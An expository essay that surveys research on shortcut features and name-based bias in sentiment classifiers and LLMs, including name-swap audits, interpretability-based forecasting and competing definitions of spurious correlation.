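Drawing that line requires labels for the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) removes this requirement by using the agreement between two models, which is the share of texts they label the same way. When accuracy follows a line, agreement between neural networks tends to follow nearly the same one. An auditor can therefore draw the line from several models' answers on unlabelled texts and use it to predict accuracy on the new data from benchmark accuracy. The method beat earlier label-free methods in the original experiments, though the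 researchers don't claim that the pattern always holds.

This method could fail if the models share a shortcut. If every model learned from the same benchmark that the actor's name means "positive", they would all agree on his 20 new reviews and all be wrong about ten of them. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a related counterexample in which researchers divided an image dataset by how blue the pictures were, which changed the balance between rare and dominant features. Their theory predicts that agreement will then no longer match accuracy.

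A name that appears in 2% of reviews would barely change the line, since the models' answers on the other 98% mostly determine it. So agreement may still predict the overall score well without revealing the failure on reviews that name the actor. An audit of names can reveal that failure but may be little help in predicting the overall score.

### Do explanations forecast better?

We found no experiment that compares the two approaches on sentiment models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes using a model's internal workings to predict its behaviour on new data as a future possibility, and calls detecting such failures a significant challenge for current methods.

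The closest comparison is *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, in which Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether individual answers by Llama 3 8B were right. Their five tasks included price comparisons and multiple-choice exams. The price task was to decide whether an item's price fell between two limits, which requires checking whether it is above the lower limit and below the upper one. The researchers used earlier findings about where the model represents these intermediate results.

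Their best method tests whether the model still uses those results on an unfamiliar question. It copies the relevant internal numbers from that question into the model while the model processes familiar questions it had answered correctly. If the output changes as the copied result requires, the model's answer to the unfamiliar question is probably right.

On familiar questions, the model's confidence often predicted accuracy about as well as the copying method did. The researchers then changed details that shouldn't matter, for example by adding typing errors or translating part of the question. The copying method was the best predictor in 8 of 10 such tests. When they changed the currency format in the price task, the method's AUC was 0.856, against 0.631 for the best confidence score. Its advantage was smaller on the exam questions, which cover many subjects and which the model answers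 through internal steps that researchers only partly understand.

This is good evidence that knowing how a model works can help predict its mistakes. But Huang and colleagues ranked individual answers by how likely they were to be right, and didn't forecast accuracy on a whole collection. They also started from a known, correct way of doing the task. An auditor of film reviews would first have to find how the model represents the critic's opinion, then check whether that representation or the actor's name decides the label.

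*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* comes closer to using a learned rule to predict behaviour on new data. The researchers trained 270 small networks to recognise correctly nested brackets. In the training data, counting brackets and checking their order gave the same answers, so the networks could learn either rule. The two rules disagree on the string ")(", which has one bracket of each kind but in the wrong order. Networks with attention heads that tracked order violations on familiar strings usually rejected new strings of this kind.

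The function of those heads was harder to determine. Disabling the networks' normal attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on new strings. Some networks even got better at applying the order rule, although the disabled heads had been a correct sign that they would use it. An auditor who only tested the effect of disabling the heads on benchmark data would have missed their importance.

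A few networks also had a rule that the benchmark couldn't have revealed. They classified new strings by the first bracket alone, but not familiar ones, where doing so would have caused many errors. In the coverage-and-precision estimate, such a rule has no coverage on the benchmark, so it doesn't affect the forecast, however many errors it causes later. The researchers point out that they had hundreds of similar networks and knew which two rules to look for, while an auditor usually has one model.

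It would be fairly easy to test this directly on sentiment classifiers. Researchers could train a few dozen on IMDB and record two accuracy forecasts for each, one from an audit of its rules and one from agreement on unlabelled reviews. They could then label several thousand reviews from another website and see which forecasts were closer to the actual accuracy, both overall and on the reviews that mention each suspect name.

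## Names in the sentiment judgements of large language models

When a name changes the sentiment judgement of a large language model that was never fine-tuned on a sentiment benchmark, a quirk in one benchmark's labels is unlikely to be the main reason. Researchers usually test for this with name swaps like CheckList's. If a model labels "another Adam Sandler film" negative and "another Morgan Freeman film" neutral, the difference may come from pretraining, the initial training on general text. If complaints often appear near Sandler's name in that text, the model may associate the name with them. The difference may also come from fine-tuning on labelled examples, as it did with the planted actors. Or the model may have learned that critics disliked many of Sandler's films and treat "another" as disapproving, as a well-informed person might.

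Swapping names isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Associations and facts are especially hard to separate because a model learns both from the same text. But using an invented name avoids the effect of anything the model has learned about a particular person, and comparing the model before and after fine-tuning shows what it learned from the labels.

### 1,319 politicians in 450 sentences

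In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) had seven models classify the sentiment towards a named person in sentences from European news. They chose 450 sentences, split equally between negative, neutral and positive, and put the names of 1,319 politicians into each one. With translations into five other languages, this produced nearly 25 million answers.

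If a sentence expresses the same sentiment towards anyone, its label shouldn't depend on the name. The researchers measure departures from this with

IC = (1/m) Σ_i H_i, where H_i = −Σ_k p_ik log p_ik.

Here m is the number of sentences, and p_ik is the share of names for which sentence i gets label k. H_i is the entropy of that sentence's labels, which is 0 if every name gets the same label. With base-2 logarithms, a sentence labelled negative for 90% of the names and neutral for 10% has an entropy of 0.47, and an even split across the three labels gives the maximum, 1.58.

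A model that answered "neutral" to everything would have an IC of 0, so Elbouanani and colleagues also report accuracy. IC doesn't show the direction of a shift in sentiment either, so they also compared average sentiment across political camps.

All 42 combinations of model and language gave inconsistent answers. Left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians got more favourable labels than average, and right-wing and far-right politicians got less favourable ones. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

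For most individuals the effect was modest. The Italian anti-Mafia judge Giovanni Falcone (+0.14) and John F. Kennedy (+0.13) had some of the highest scores. Donald Trump scored −0.23, Marine Le Pen −0.28, Joseph Stalin −0.34 and Adolf Hitler −0.81. If these are plain averages of −1, 0 and 1, the models labelled at least 81% of the sentences containing Hitler's name negative, though only a third were. They would also have misclassified dozens of sentences that were positive about him, as if they had been asked to judge Hitler rather than the writer's opinion of him.

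The prompt may also have affected Le Pen's score, because one of its nine worked examples with real names was a negative sentence about her.

The researchers also had GPT-4 invent a counterpart for each politician, with the same gender, birth year and country. With these names, the differences between political camps largely disappeared and accuracy rose slightly. The invented names' scores ranged only from −0.057 (Vladimir Antonov, among others) to +0.036 (Talita Ribeiro). Women's names still scored slightly higher than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names slightly lower than Western ones.

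So most of the effect comes from what the models have learned about these politicians, and little from the kind of name. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) fits this pattern. When models summarised résumés under names that suggested different races and genders, the average sentiment of the summaries differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the paper measured the wording of the models' summaries rather than their sentiment judgements. Replacing the politicians' names with invented ones also removes both facts and associations, so it doesn't show which of the two moved the scores.

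### Why a better model may be less even-handed

Qwen-72B and Llama 3 70B favoured and penalised political camps more strongly than their smaller versions, Qwen-7B and Llama 3 8B. In Arabic, for instance, Llama 3 8B showed no significant penalty for far-right politicians, but Llama 3 70B did. The larger Llama also did better at the task, scoring an F1 of 0.74 against 0.66 on the French sentences with their original names. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that larger models absorb more of the implicit patterns in their training text.

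A follow-up with sixteen models found the same trend as the two pairs of models, which were weak evidence on their own. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested how models judged 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries on tasks that included sentiment, financial risk and diplomatic credibility. The models again favoured left-wing politicians over right-wing ones. They also preferred Western companies and penalised defence and pharmaceutical firms. Larger models showed more bias. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced it, which suggests that much of the bias was already present after pretraining.

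The follow-up scores each name in each sentence as

δ = (s − μ) / σ,

and then averages over sentences. Here s is the average label value, weighted by the model's probabilities, and μ and σ are the mean and spread of s across all names in that sentence. Dividing by the spread removes the size of the effect. A name that always adds 0.01 gets a score of 1 if names typically differ by 0.01, and so does a name that always adds 0.5 if names typically differ by 0.5. The score therefore shows how consistently a model ranks one name above others, and a name can score highly without ever changing a label. If the finding about larger models rests on this score, it may mean that they treat names more consistently and not that names move their answers further.

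None of the sixteen models is newer than Qwen3, and nobody appears to have published a comparable name-swap test on the leading models released in 2026. People already use such models for this kind of work, though. *Does Welsh media need a review?* (2026) has Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how a news site treats each political party. The author checked 50 of its classifications and agreed with 92%. That suggests gross errors are uncommon, but 50 mentions are too few to reveal a modest bias against one party. Rerunning the same passages with the party names swapped would have been a better test for such bias.

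### Earnings reports with and without the company's name

For companies, researchers often compare a text that names the firm with one that doesn't. Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, took passages about business results from the earnings reports of companies listed in Tokyo. Seven models rated each passage from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with a prompt that gave the company's name and once with a prompt that didn't. The bias is the first rating minus the second. These percentages come from the counts they report:

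| Model | Higher with the name | Lower with the name | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.7% | 16.9% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 4.8% | 82.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.0% | 16.2% | 80.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 4.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.3% | 4.2% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 8.8% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.1% | 1.7% | 97.2% |

Nearly all the changes were by one point. Qwen2-7B looks the steadiest, but it gave valid ratings to only 1,876 pairs, compared with about 10,000 for each of the others.

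Nakagawa and colleagues conclude that stronger models change their ratings less. That holds for the GPT and Claude models, but Gemini 1.5 Pro changed more ratings than the lighter Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their conclusion also contrasts with the politician results, where the larger models were more biased. The two studies measure different things, though, and a model can change its ratings less often but more consistently in one direction.

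GPT-4o raised its rating nearly three times as often as it lowered it, while Claude 3 Haiku lowered its rating five times as often as it raised it. Adding any name might have caused some of these changes, regardless of the company. Testing an invented company name would have provided a baseline, as neutral words did in the CheckList tests.

The researchers also found that the kinds of companies that benefited differed from model to model. They write that GPT-3.5 penalised small firms, but in their figures the companies it rated higher with the name included were smaller, on average, than those it rated lower.

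If the name brought in useful knowledge, the companies whose ratings rose should have gone on to do better than those whose ratings fell. With GPT-3.5, their share returns were 1.4 percentage points higher over 60 trading days, after allowing for market movements. But this was one of 28 comparisons that Nakagawa and colleagues made, across seven models and four time spans, and three passed a 10% significance test, about as many as one would expect by chance. The reports also date from 2019 to 2023, so the models may have learned in training how some of these companies fared afterwards.

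*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites evidence that language models favour shares in large companies, and that models trained in the United States make overly optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms. The second finding seems to conflict with the sixteen-model audit, which found a preference for Western companies. But forecasting a firm's results is a different task from labelling a sentence about it, and a bias in one may not appear in the other.

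### Neutral posts about Mondays

Ordinary words can have the same effect as names. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) gave five language models social media posts that people had labelled neutral. In one post, the writer was surprised that the next day would be Monday. GPT-3.5 labelled it negative, with the explanation that the writer wasn't looking forward to the working week, although the post doesn't mention work or dread.

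The table shows how often each model labelled a neutral post positive or negative. The first row is for a smaller RoBERTa model fine-tuned on tweets.

| Model | Tweets: "positive" | Tweets: "negative" | Reddit: "positive" | Reddit: "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on tweets | 14.3% | 13.0% | 14.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1% | 33.3% | 17.1% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 26.5% | 26.1% | 52.0% |
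| DeepSeek 7B | 39.6% | 39.1% | 10.6% | 80.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5% | 21.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.7% | 35.5% | 25.8% | 60.4% |

The language models got between 62.5% and 91.3% of the neutral posts wrong. RoBERTa got 27.3% of the tweets and 57.2% of the Reddit comments wrong. A model fine-tuned on the Reddit data got 21.0% of the comments wrong.

Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to associations from pretraining, such as one between work and unhappiness. The language models may also have erred because they weren't given these annotators' dividing line between neutral and mildly negative, which a fine-tuned model learns from the labels. Many people would find the post about Monday somewhat gloomy, for example.

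The researchers sorted posts by the share of their words in categories such as work, money, family and death, and found that many of these shares correlated moderately to strongly with error rates. But for each correlation, they used the average error rate of a group of similar posts in place of each post's own result. This removes most of the variation between individual posts, so the words predict errors on single posts less well than the correlations suggest. The researchers also note that correlation doesn't show the words caused the errors. Changing "Monday" to "Thursday" in a post and having the model judge it again would test that directly.

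*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested how models judge sentiment towards topics. Several larger models missed many of the positive labels on political topics, though they were usually right when they did answer "positive". The test had only 30 topics in all, so a few answers could change the result.

### When sentiment is the shortcut

In the studies so far, the model has to judge sentiment, and a name or topic distorts its judgement. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, reverses these roles. The task is to label a news article as left, centre or right, and the possible shortcut is the article's sentiment towards its topics. Positive sentiment towards immigration may be more common in left-wing articles, but it doesn't by itself make an article left-wing.

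Chatterjee used 1,265 articles already labelled by experts at AllSides, a website that rates political bias in news. Llama 3.3 70B scored the sentiment towards each topic. Three models then labelled the articles' ideology: GPT-4o-mini, a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on AllSides labels, and Llama 3.3 70B.

Some topics attract both harsh language and articles from one side, so a plain correlation between sentiment and label could mislead. Chatterjee used double machine learning, which first predicts the ideology label Y and the sentiment F from the topics T that an article covers. It then relates what is left over:

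Y − Ŷ(T) = θ × (F − F̂(T)) + error.

The labels left, centre and right count as 0, 1 and 2, so a negative θ means more positive sentiment goes with a label further left. Chatterjee estimated θ for nine groups of related topics.

| Annotator | F1 score against the experts | Topic groups with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 72.48 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.61 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.07 | 1 |
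| Human experts | – | 0 |

The fine-tuned model was by far the best at matching the experts' labels, but its labels also depended most on sentiment. The F1 score couldn't have shown this dependence, because relying on sentiment can raise the score if sentiment and ideology are correlated in AllSides articles.

Chatterjee writes in the abstract that only the fine-tuned model showed significant effects for topic groups, but the detailed results also include one for the ordinary GPT-4o-mini, on electoral politics. The effects are also small. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, a one-point increase in warmth on social issues moved the fine-tuned model's label 0.023 of a step to the left. Four of the 36 tests, which covered four annotators and nine topic groups, were significant, and about two would be expected by chance.

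A closer analysis of the 335 articles about foreign affairs and climate found a larger effect. When sentiment rose from −0.3 to neutral, the fine-tuned model's label moved left by about a tenth of a step, and the shift was significant only for this model. But in the main analysis of the same topics, the estimate for the human experts was −0.014, almost identical to the fine-tuned model's −0.013, though less certain. The better evidence for a shortcut comes from social issues and the Trump presidency, where fine-tuning made the model's labels depend on sentiment in the opposite direction to the experts'.

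All of this also relies on Llama's sentiment scores, which nobody checked against human readers.

### When a different answer may be right

Changing the name in a sentence can change its meaning, in which case a different label may be correct. Elbouanani and colleagues illustrate their method with a sentence about someone who has limited means but helped to solve a conflict. They expect the label to stay the same whichever name is used. But if the name belongs to a billionaire, the claim about limited means is false, and a reader may suspect sarcasm.

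They tried to prevent this by rejecting sentences that fit only one person, such as one about Angela Merkel's coalition talks with Germany's Social Democrats. But the filter accepted a sentence in which someone recommends that Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties. If Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's former prime minister, replaces Mussolini, the sentence conveys something quite different about the person named.

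A company's name can also provide context for judging a text. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) gives the example of an announcement of job cuts, which may confirm that a struggling retailer is in deeper trouble but could mean sensible cost-cutting at a healthy firm. Replacing the name with "FIRM_1" makes the two announcements identical, so it removes useful information along with any prejudice. In that study, the more removing the name changed a text's score, the less predictive the anonymised text's score was.

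The sentiment of a word in a film review also depends on context. *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?* points out that "childish" can be praise for a film aimed at children and criticism of one aimed at adults. A director known for family films would make praise the more likely reading.

The clarity of the rest of the text can help separate legitimate variation from error. Under Matton and colleagues' formula, a name can decide the label of an ambiguous text but should rarely change the label of a clear one. The 2026 audit by Elbouanani and colleagues uses sentences written so that the label should be the same whatever the name. In one, partners ask for proof of someone's funding claims and the claims do not hold up. The right answer is "not credible" whether the sentence names Sweden or Algeria, so a label that changes with the country is hard to defend. People could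 also rate the swapped sentences, which would show how much a name affects human readers, but the politician study includes no such ratings.

Another objection is that a swap can create text that people rarely write. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, put racial adjectives into template sentences, such as a definition that begins "A White cartoonist is". They fine-tuned ten models on sentences from the Stanford treebank and prompted several models without fine-tuning. Across models and sets of templates, the models wrongly labelled sentences about White people as negative unusually often.

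Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that this result comes from the wording rather than from prejudice against White people. American writers often mention that a president or a cartoonist is Black but usually leave "White" unsaid, a difference that linguists call markedness. "White cartoonist" is therefore unusual, and the models may be reacting to that. The researchers haven't shown that this causes the effect.

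Swapping personal names avoids odd-sounding adjectives, but a name can also be out of place in a sentence. A sentence from European news may read normally with Merkel's name and strangely with an American civil rights activist's. An invented name can help here too. If the model labels the sentence differently for an out-of-place politician than for an invented person who is just as out of place, the strangeness alone can't explain the difference.

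## Which rules count as cheating

Almost anyone would object to the earlier model that predicted pneumonia from a metal token in the X-ray, but their reasons might differ. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list four: the token is irrelevant to the disease, the rule fails at other hospitals, no doctor would diagnose a patient that way, and wrong answers could harm people. Bell and Wang drew this list from how machine-learning researchers justify calling a correlation spurious. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal, but very few of the first 65 papers they analysed relied on a formal causal definition.

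These objections don't always apply together. Bell and Wang point out that the range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet it is stable enough that bright nights could help someone predict the tides. A director's name may work in a similar way. Spielberg's directing a film puts his name in the review and also makes a good verdict more likely, although the name itself doesn't make the critic like the film.

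### Judging the word or its record

Wang and Culotta ask people whether a word should, all else being equal, help decide the label, which avoids the debate about causality. The criterion is easy to apply, and their two annotators disagreed mainly over slang and abbreviations. But it classifies each word the same way in every sentence, which works badly for a word like *not*, whose effect depends on the words around it.

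Other researchers judge a rule by how well it works. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, describe a common definition under which a feature is spurious if it works for particular examples but doesn't hold in general. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut in a similar way. Under these definitions, no one has to decide what a word means, but someone still has to decide how often a rule may fail and which new data to test it on, since even the rule that *masterpiece* signals a positive review fails on "hardly a masterpiece". A verdict can also go out of date without any change to the model. For example, the rule about Spielberg's name becomes a shortcut once his films stop doing well.

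### Why every word might be suspect

Gardner and colleagues don't try to separate good words from bad ones. They argue that "amazing" can appear in a negation, a metaphor or a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader never decides by that word alone. They define a competency problem as a task in which, with two labels,

P(positive | word) = 1/2 for every word,

so that only combinations of words reveal the label. Their z-test for suspect words measures departures from this standard. By this standard, every link between a single word and a label is spurious, including the link between "amazing" and praise.

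They accept that such links can be useful, as when a model uses "amazing" to classify real film reviews. But when the goal is to build a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment, they call the word a "red herring" that a proper test has to control for.

Data that meet this standard are hard to make. Gardner and colleagues prove, under assumptions they call very strong, that editing texts removes the links between words and labels if the edits change the correct label half of the time. When researchers edited a set of yes/no questions, the answer changed 43% of the time for a typical word, and almost no word in the edited questions still had a detectable link to the answer. The edits in the IMDB contrast sets reversed the label every time, but the words in the edited reviews were tied to labels about as strongly as before, probably because a name the editor leaves in place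 moves from one label to the other.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the standard treats different kinds of link between words and labels alike. He builds a toy grammar whose sentences combine a food, a linking phrase and a description, such as "the pizza was delicious". Suppose the writers prefer pizza to sushi. The grammar produces praise of pizza and criticism of sushi with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and criticism of pizza and praise of sushi with probability (1 − α)/4 each. If α is 0.5, 75% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" therefore predicts the label, but changing it to "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the sentence just as positive.

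The reverse can also happen. Suppose the grammar produces these four endings equally often:

| Ending | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| was delicious | Positive |
| wasn't disappointing | Positive |
| was disappointing | Negative |
| wasn't delicious | Negative |

Half of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, as are half of those with "wasn't", so neither word predicts the label by itself. But changing either one reverses the sentiment.

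Such an exact balance would be rare. If 95% of positive sentences and 80% of negative ones avoid negation, then 83% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, compared with 20% of those with "wasn't". Eisenstein argues that such imbalances don't meet any reasonable definition of bias. A larger grammar would need more of these exact balances to keep its words uncorrelated with the label, so he expects nearly every word in real text to correlate with it. If he is right, a correlation alone can't show which words are a problem.

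Eisenstein would focus on words that predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change the correct label. The sentiment of a film review, he writes, should be "invariant to (though not independent of)" the identities of the actors. He argues that such links are likely to be fragile, since we can easily imagine a group of reviewers who dislike pizza but not one that uses "amazing" as an insult.

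His reply does little to weaken the case for balanced tests. A logistic regression over single words would learn nothing from the four equally common endings, while a model that handles negation could classify them all correctly, so such data distinguish the two models. But if a model is meant to classify real reviews, a link between "amazing" and praise is no reason to stop it from using the word.

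### What happens when a feature changes

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the idea of changing a feature into a formal requirement. An analyst first chooses something that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as the actor or the genre, and calls it Z. X(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant if

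f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′.

Name swaps test this directly. A model fails if its predicted star rating changes when "Hugh Grant" replaces "Adam Sandler".

An auditor can also check one consequence of the requirement without editing any reviews. If critics decide on a rating and then write a review to explain it, an invariant model's scores for positive reviews must have the same distribution whichever actor is in the film, and so must its scores for negative reviews. A different condition can apply when the text comes first, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful.

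Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with penalties for violating one condition or the other. On clothing reviews with a planted marker, they measured the share of predictions that changed when the marker did. The penalty that matched how the labels arose cut this share to 1.4%. The other penalty's best result was 2.8%, and strong versions of it lowered accuracy. Meeting either condition doesn't guarantee that a prediction will stay the same when the marker changes, though, because the conditions concern whole groups of reviews, not individual ones.

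The order of rating and text also affects what a "true label" is. In a simpler form of the invariance criterion that is often used, a rule is bad if changing the feature would leave the true label unchanged. This works if the label is what a reader would say about the edited text, as in the Stanford treebank. It can't be taken literally for star ratings, because once a critic has given a film two stars, no edit to the text changes them, and even a rule based on the word *masterpiece* would count as bad.

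Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, measure a feature's effect on the label with two probabilities:

- **Necessity:** among texts that have the feature and the label, the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- **Sufficiency:** among texts that have neither, the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

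Suppose that replacing "not" would change the verdict in 60 of 100 negative snippets that contain it, while adding "not" would turn only 20 of 100 positive snippets negative. The word then has a necessity of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.2. Spielberg's name would score close to 0 on both. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as 1 minus sufficiency, so both words count as spurious, but they want a model to ignore the name and to use "not" in combination with the words around it.

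Their experiments support this distinction, though they used sentence pairs rather than reviews. They tested RoBERTa on an irrelevant feature (an added "!!") and a necessary one (the share of words the two sentences have in common). They balanced the training data so that neither feature predicted the label, then trained on examples with one value of a feature and tested on examples with the other. Switching the "!!" feature made little difference, but models trained on pairs with many shared words did badly on pairs with few. Erasing information about shared words from the model's internal representations lowered accuracy sharply, while erasing information about "!!" didn't. A repair that is safe for names could therefore damage a model's handling of negation.

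### Five features under five criteria

None of these researchers classified all five features below, so most of the verdicts come from applying their definitions. "Fair" means a model may use the feature.

| Feature | Human judgement | Stability | No single words | Invariance | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "spielberg" | Cheating | Depends on his next films | Cheating | Cheating | Cheating (low on both) |
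| "4/10" | Fair | Fair where scores are out of ten | Cheating only if the ban covers phrases | Fair | Fair (nearly sufficient) |
| "masterpiece" | Fair | Fair | Cheating | Fair | Fair (often sufficient) |
| "not" | Disputed | Cheating if used alone | Cheating | Fair | Fair only in combination (necessary, not sufficient) |
| "horror" | Cheating | Depends on the collection | Cheating | Depends on the use | Usually cheating, but it can affect other words |

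The **"Spielberg"** rule fails every criterion except stability, which depends only on whether the rule keeps working. Sometimes, though, a name or title does express the verdict. Joshi and colleagues give the example "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". "He is no Spielberg" uses the director's name in the same way.

Ross and colleagues treat a model's reliance on ratings such as "4/10" as an artifact of the dataset. It is strange to call such a rating spurious, because a critic who writes it has stated the verdict outright. Still, their concern makes sense if IMDB is supposed to test reading. The rule can also give the wrong answer, for example when a critic gives an earlier film 4/10 and praises the new one. The ban on single words doesn't cover "4/10" because it is a phrase, but Gardner and colleagues accept that one might want to control for more complex features too.

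Relying on "masterpiece" counts as cheating only under the ban on single words, unless Joshi and colleagues' definition is read strictly. Under that reading the word is also spurious, because adding it doesn't always make a review positive. Joshi and colleagues admit that this reading might make every feature in language spurious, and suggest that in practice a feature with high sufficiency should count as genuine.

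People disagree about whether relying on "not" is cheating, as the developers' dispute over "n't" showed. Changing the word often changes the opinion, so a model should respond to it. Swapping it therefore can't reveal whether a model treats every "not" as criticism. A tester has to keep "not" and change the words around it, but then the result also depends on the new words. Joshi and colleagues ran into this problem with shared words. On pairs where high word overlap suggested the wrong answer, RoBERTa got 93.6% right in one test set but only 56.2% in another, which also required more grammatical knowledge.

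Kaushik and colleagues' linear model treated "horror" as a negative word. Veitch and colleagues describe how the genre could instead predict praise, if a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews and only excellent horror films attract that many. They say the application determines whether it is acceptable for a model to use genre to predict sentiment.

Genre can also change what other words mean. "Terrifying" is praise for a horror film but a warning about a children's film. A model strictly invariant to genre would have to ignore the word, because critics would use it less often if the film were a comedy. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant model can discard information that would be useful on every kind of data they consider.

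### What balancing throws away

Balancing a dataset means adding or removing texts until a feature no longer predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing single words is too little to remove every shortcut, and that balancing everything leaves nothing to learn. They start with four training texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
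| not bad | Positive |

In a dataset that labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "not good" and "very bad" negative, each word appears once under each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could learn what the words mean, or it could memorise the four pairs. A model that had memorised them would label "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good", and would have to guess about "good". Preventing a model from relying on memorised pairs would require balancing pairs of words across the labels, then longer combinations. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, each text appears equally often under both labels, and the model has no pattern left to learn.

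They also argue that full balancing would be a bad idea even if it were possible. Readers fill in what a text leaves out by assuming what is usually true, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. A model trained on a dataset in which half of the people who get gifts are unhappy would not learn this. Another of their examples, that Joe Biden is president of the United States, was true when they wrote in 2022 and is false in 2026. They knew that such facts can stop being true and still thought a model should learn them.

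One answer is to balance only the features that shouldn't matter. The experiments with "!!" suggest that this works. Making Spielberg's name equally common in good and bad reviews wouldn't remove any information about what "dull" means. It would remove the information that his films are usually good, but a model doesn't need that to understand a critic's words. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can help models generalise.

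Another option is to balance only the test set. The objection to balancing applies mainly to training sets, because balancing them stops a model from learning useful facts. A balanced test set only measures whether a model can follow the text when it contradicts those facts.

### The case for using Spielberg's name

If the task is to predict the rating, there is a good case for using a director's name, because the director's record is evidence about the rating. Pang and Lee described their task as inferring "the author's implied numerical rating". The labels in the earlier film-review dataset from *Thumbs up?* also came from reviewers' stars or scores.

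Suppose a snippet reads only "Spielberg returns to outer space", and 90% of the reviews of his films are positive. A model that uses his name will classify about 90% of such snippets correctly, while a model that ignores it can only guess. A film journalist betting on the number of stars would use the name too.

If the task is to read the opinion in the text, the right answer is "neutral" or "can't tell", because the snippet doesn't contain one. Spielberg's record is evidence about the film, but it doesn't add an opinion to the sentence. The opinion in a review's text often differs from its rating. *Fault of Our Stars* (2026) found that the two disagreed in 18.6% of a collection of visitor reviews. The mismatches commonly involved people who rated conservatively or gave five stars out of obligation. Film benchmarks may have fewer mismatches, especially if they leave out lukewarm scores, but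 even a perfect reader would predict some of their ratings wrongly.

This defence of the name rule would also justify using a critic's identity or the film's average score on another website, since both are evidence about the rating. The best predictor might then look up the film and barely use the review. The benchmarks' makers seem to have wanted models to rely on the review itself. IMDB's makers tried to stop models from gaining by memorising films, and *Thumbs up?* used fewer than 20 reviews per author in each category so that a few prolific reviewers wouldn't dominate the data. Pang and Lee's word "implied" also suggests that they wanted the rating to come from what the author wrote.

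### Cheating and error

Whether a rule is cheating depends first on the task statement. The name rule is legitimate if the task is to predict star ratings by any available means, but it is cheating if the task is to read opinions. Many benchmarks leave the task unclear because they use ratings as labels but present the results as a measure of how well models understand sentiment.

Whether a rule counts as cheating can depend on the intended use, even when the task statement is clear. Suppose a studio wants to know how critics received Spielberg's new film. Of 100 reviews, 40 are clearly positive, 40 are clearly negative, and 20 are lukewarm, ten leaning positive and ten leaning negative. A model that labels the lukewarm reviews positive because they mention Spielberg would count 60 positive reviews instead of 50. Its mistakes all inflate the positive count, so collecting more reviews won't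 help. The same rule might reduce mistakes for a website filling in missing ratings for thousands of old films.

The type of model matters most for words like "not". A logistic regression has to treat every "not" alike, but a fine-tuned language model may combine it properly with the rest of the sentence. An auditor who finds "not" on a list of important words therefore can't tell from the list alone whether the model is using a shortcut or handling the negation correctly.

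Cheating is also different from error. The earlier model that labelled every review naming a certain actor as positive was right about 18 of 20 benchmark reviews, but it was cheating on all 20 if the test was meant to measure reading. A model that takes "what a masterpiece" literally in a sarcastic review makes an error, but it has used a word that bears on the opinion. Training on examples of sarcasm might fix that error, but training on more reviews from the same source wouldn't fix the rule about the actor.

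Some texts have no correct sentiment label. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SST-2 the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased, but the model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Three attribution methods each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest letting models decline to answer in such cases, since a model that always has to choose a label does no worse by using a weak clue.

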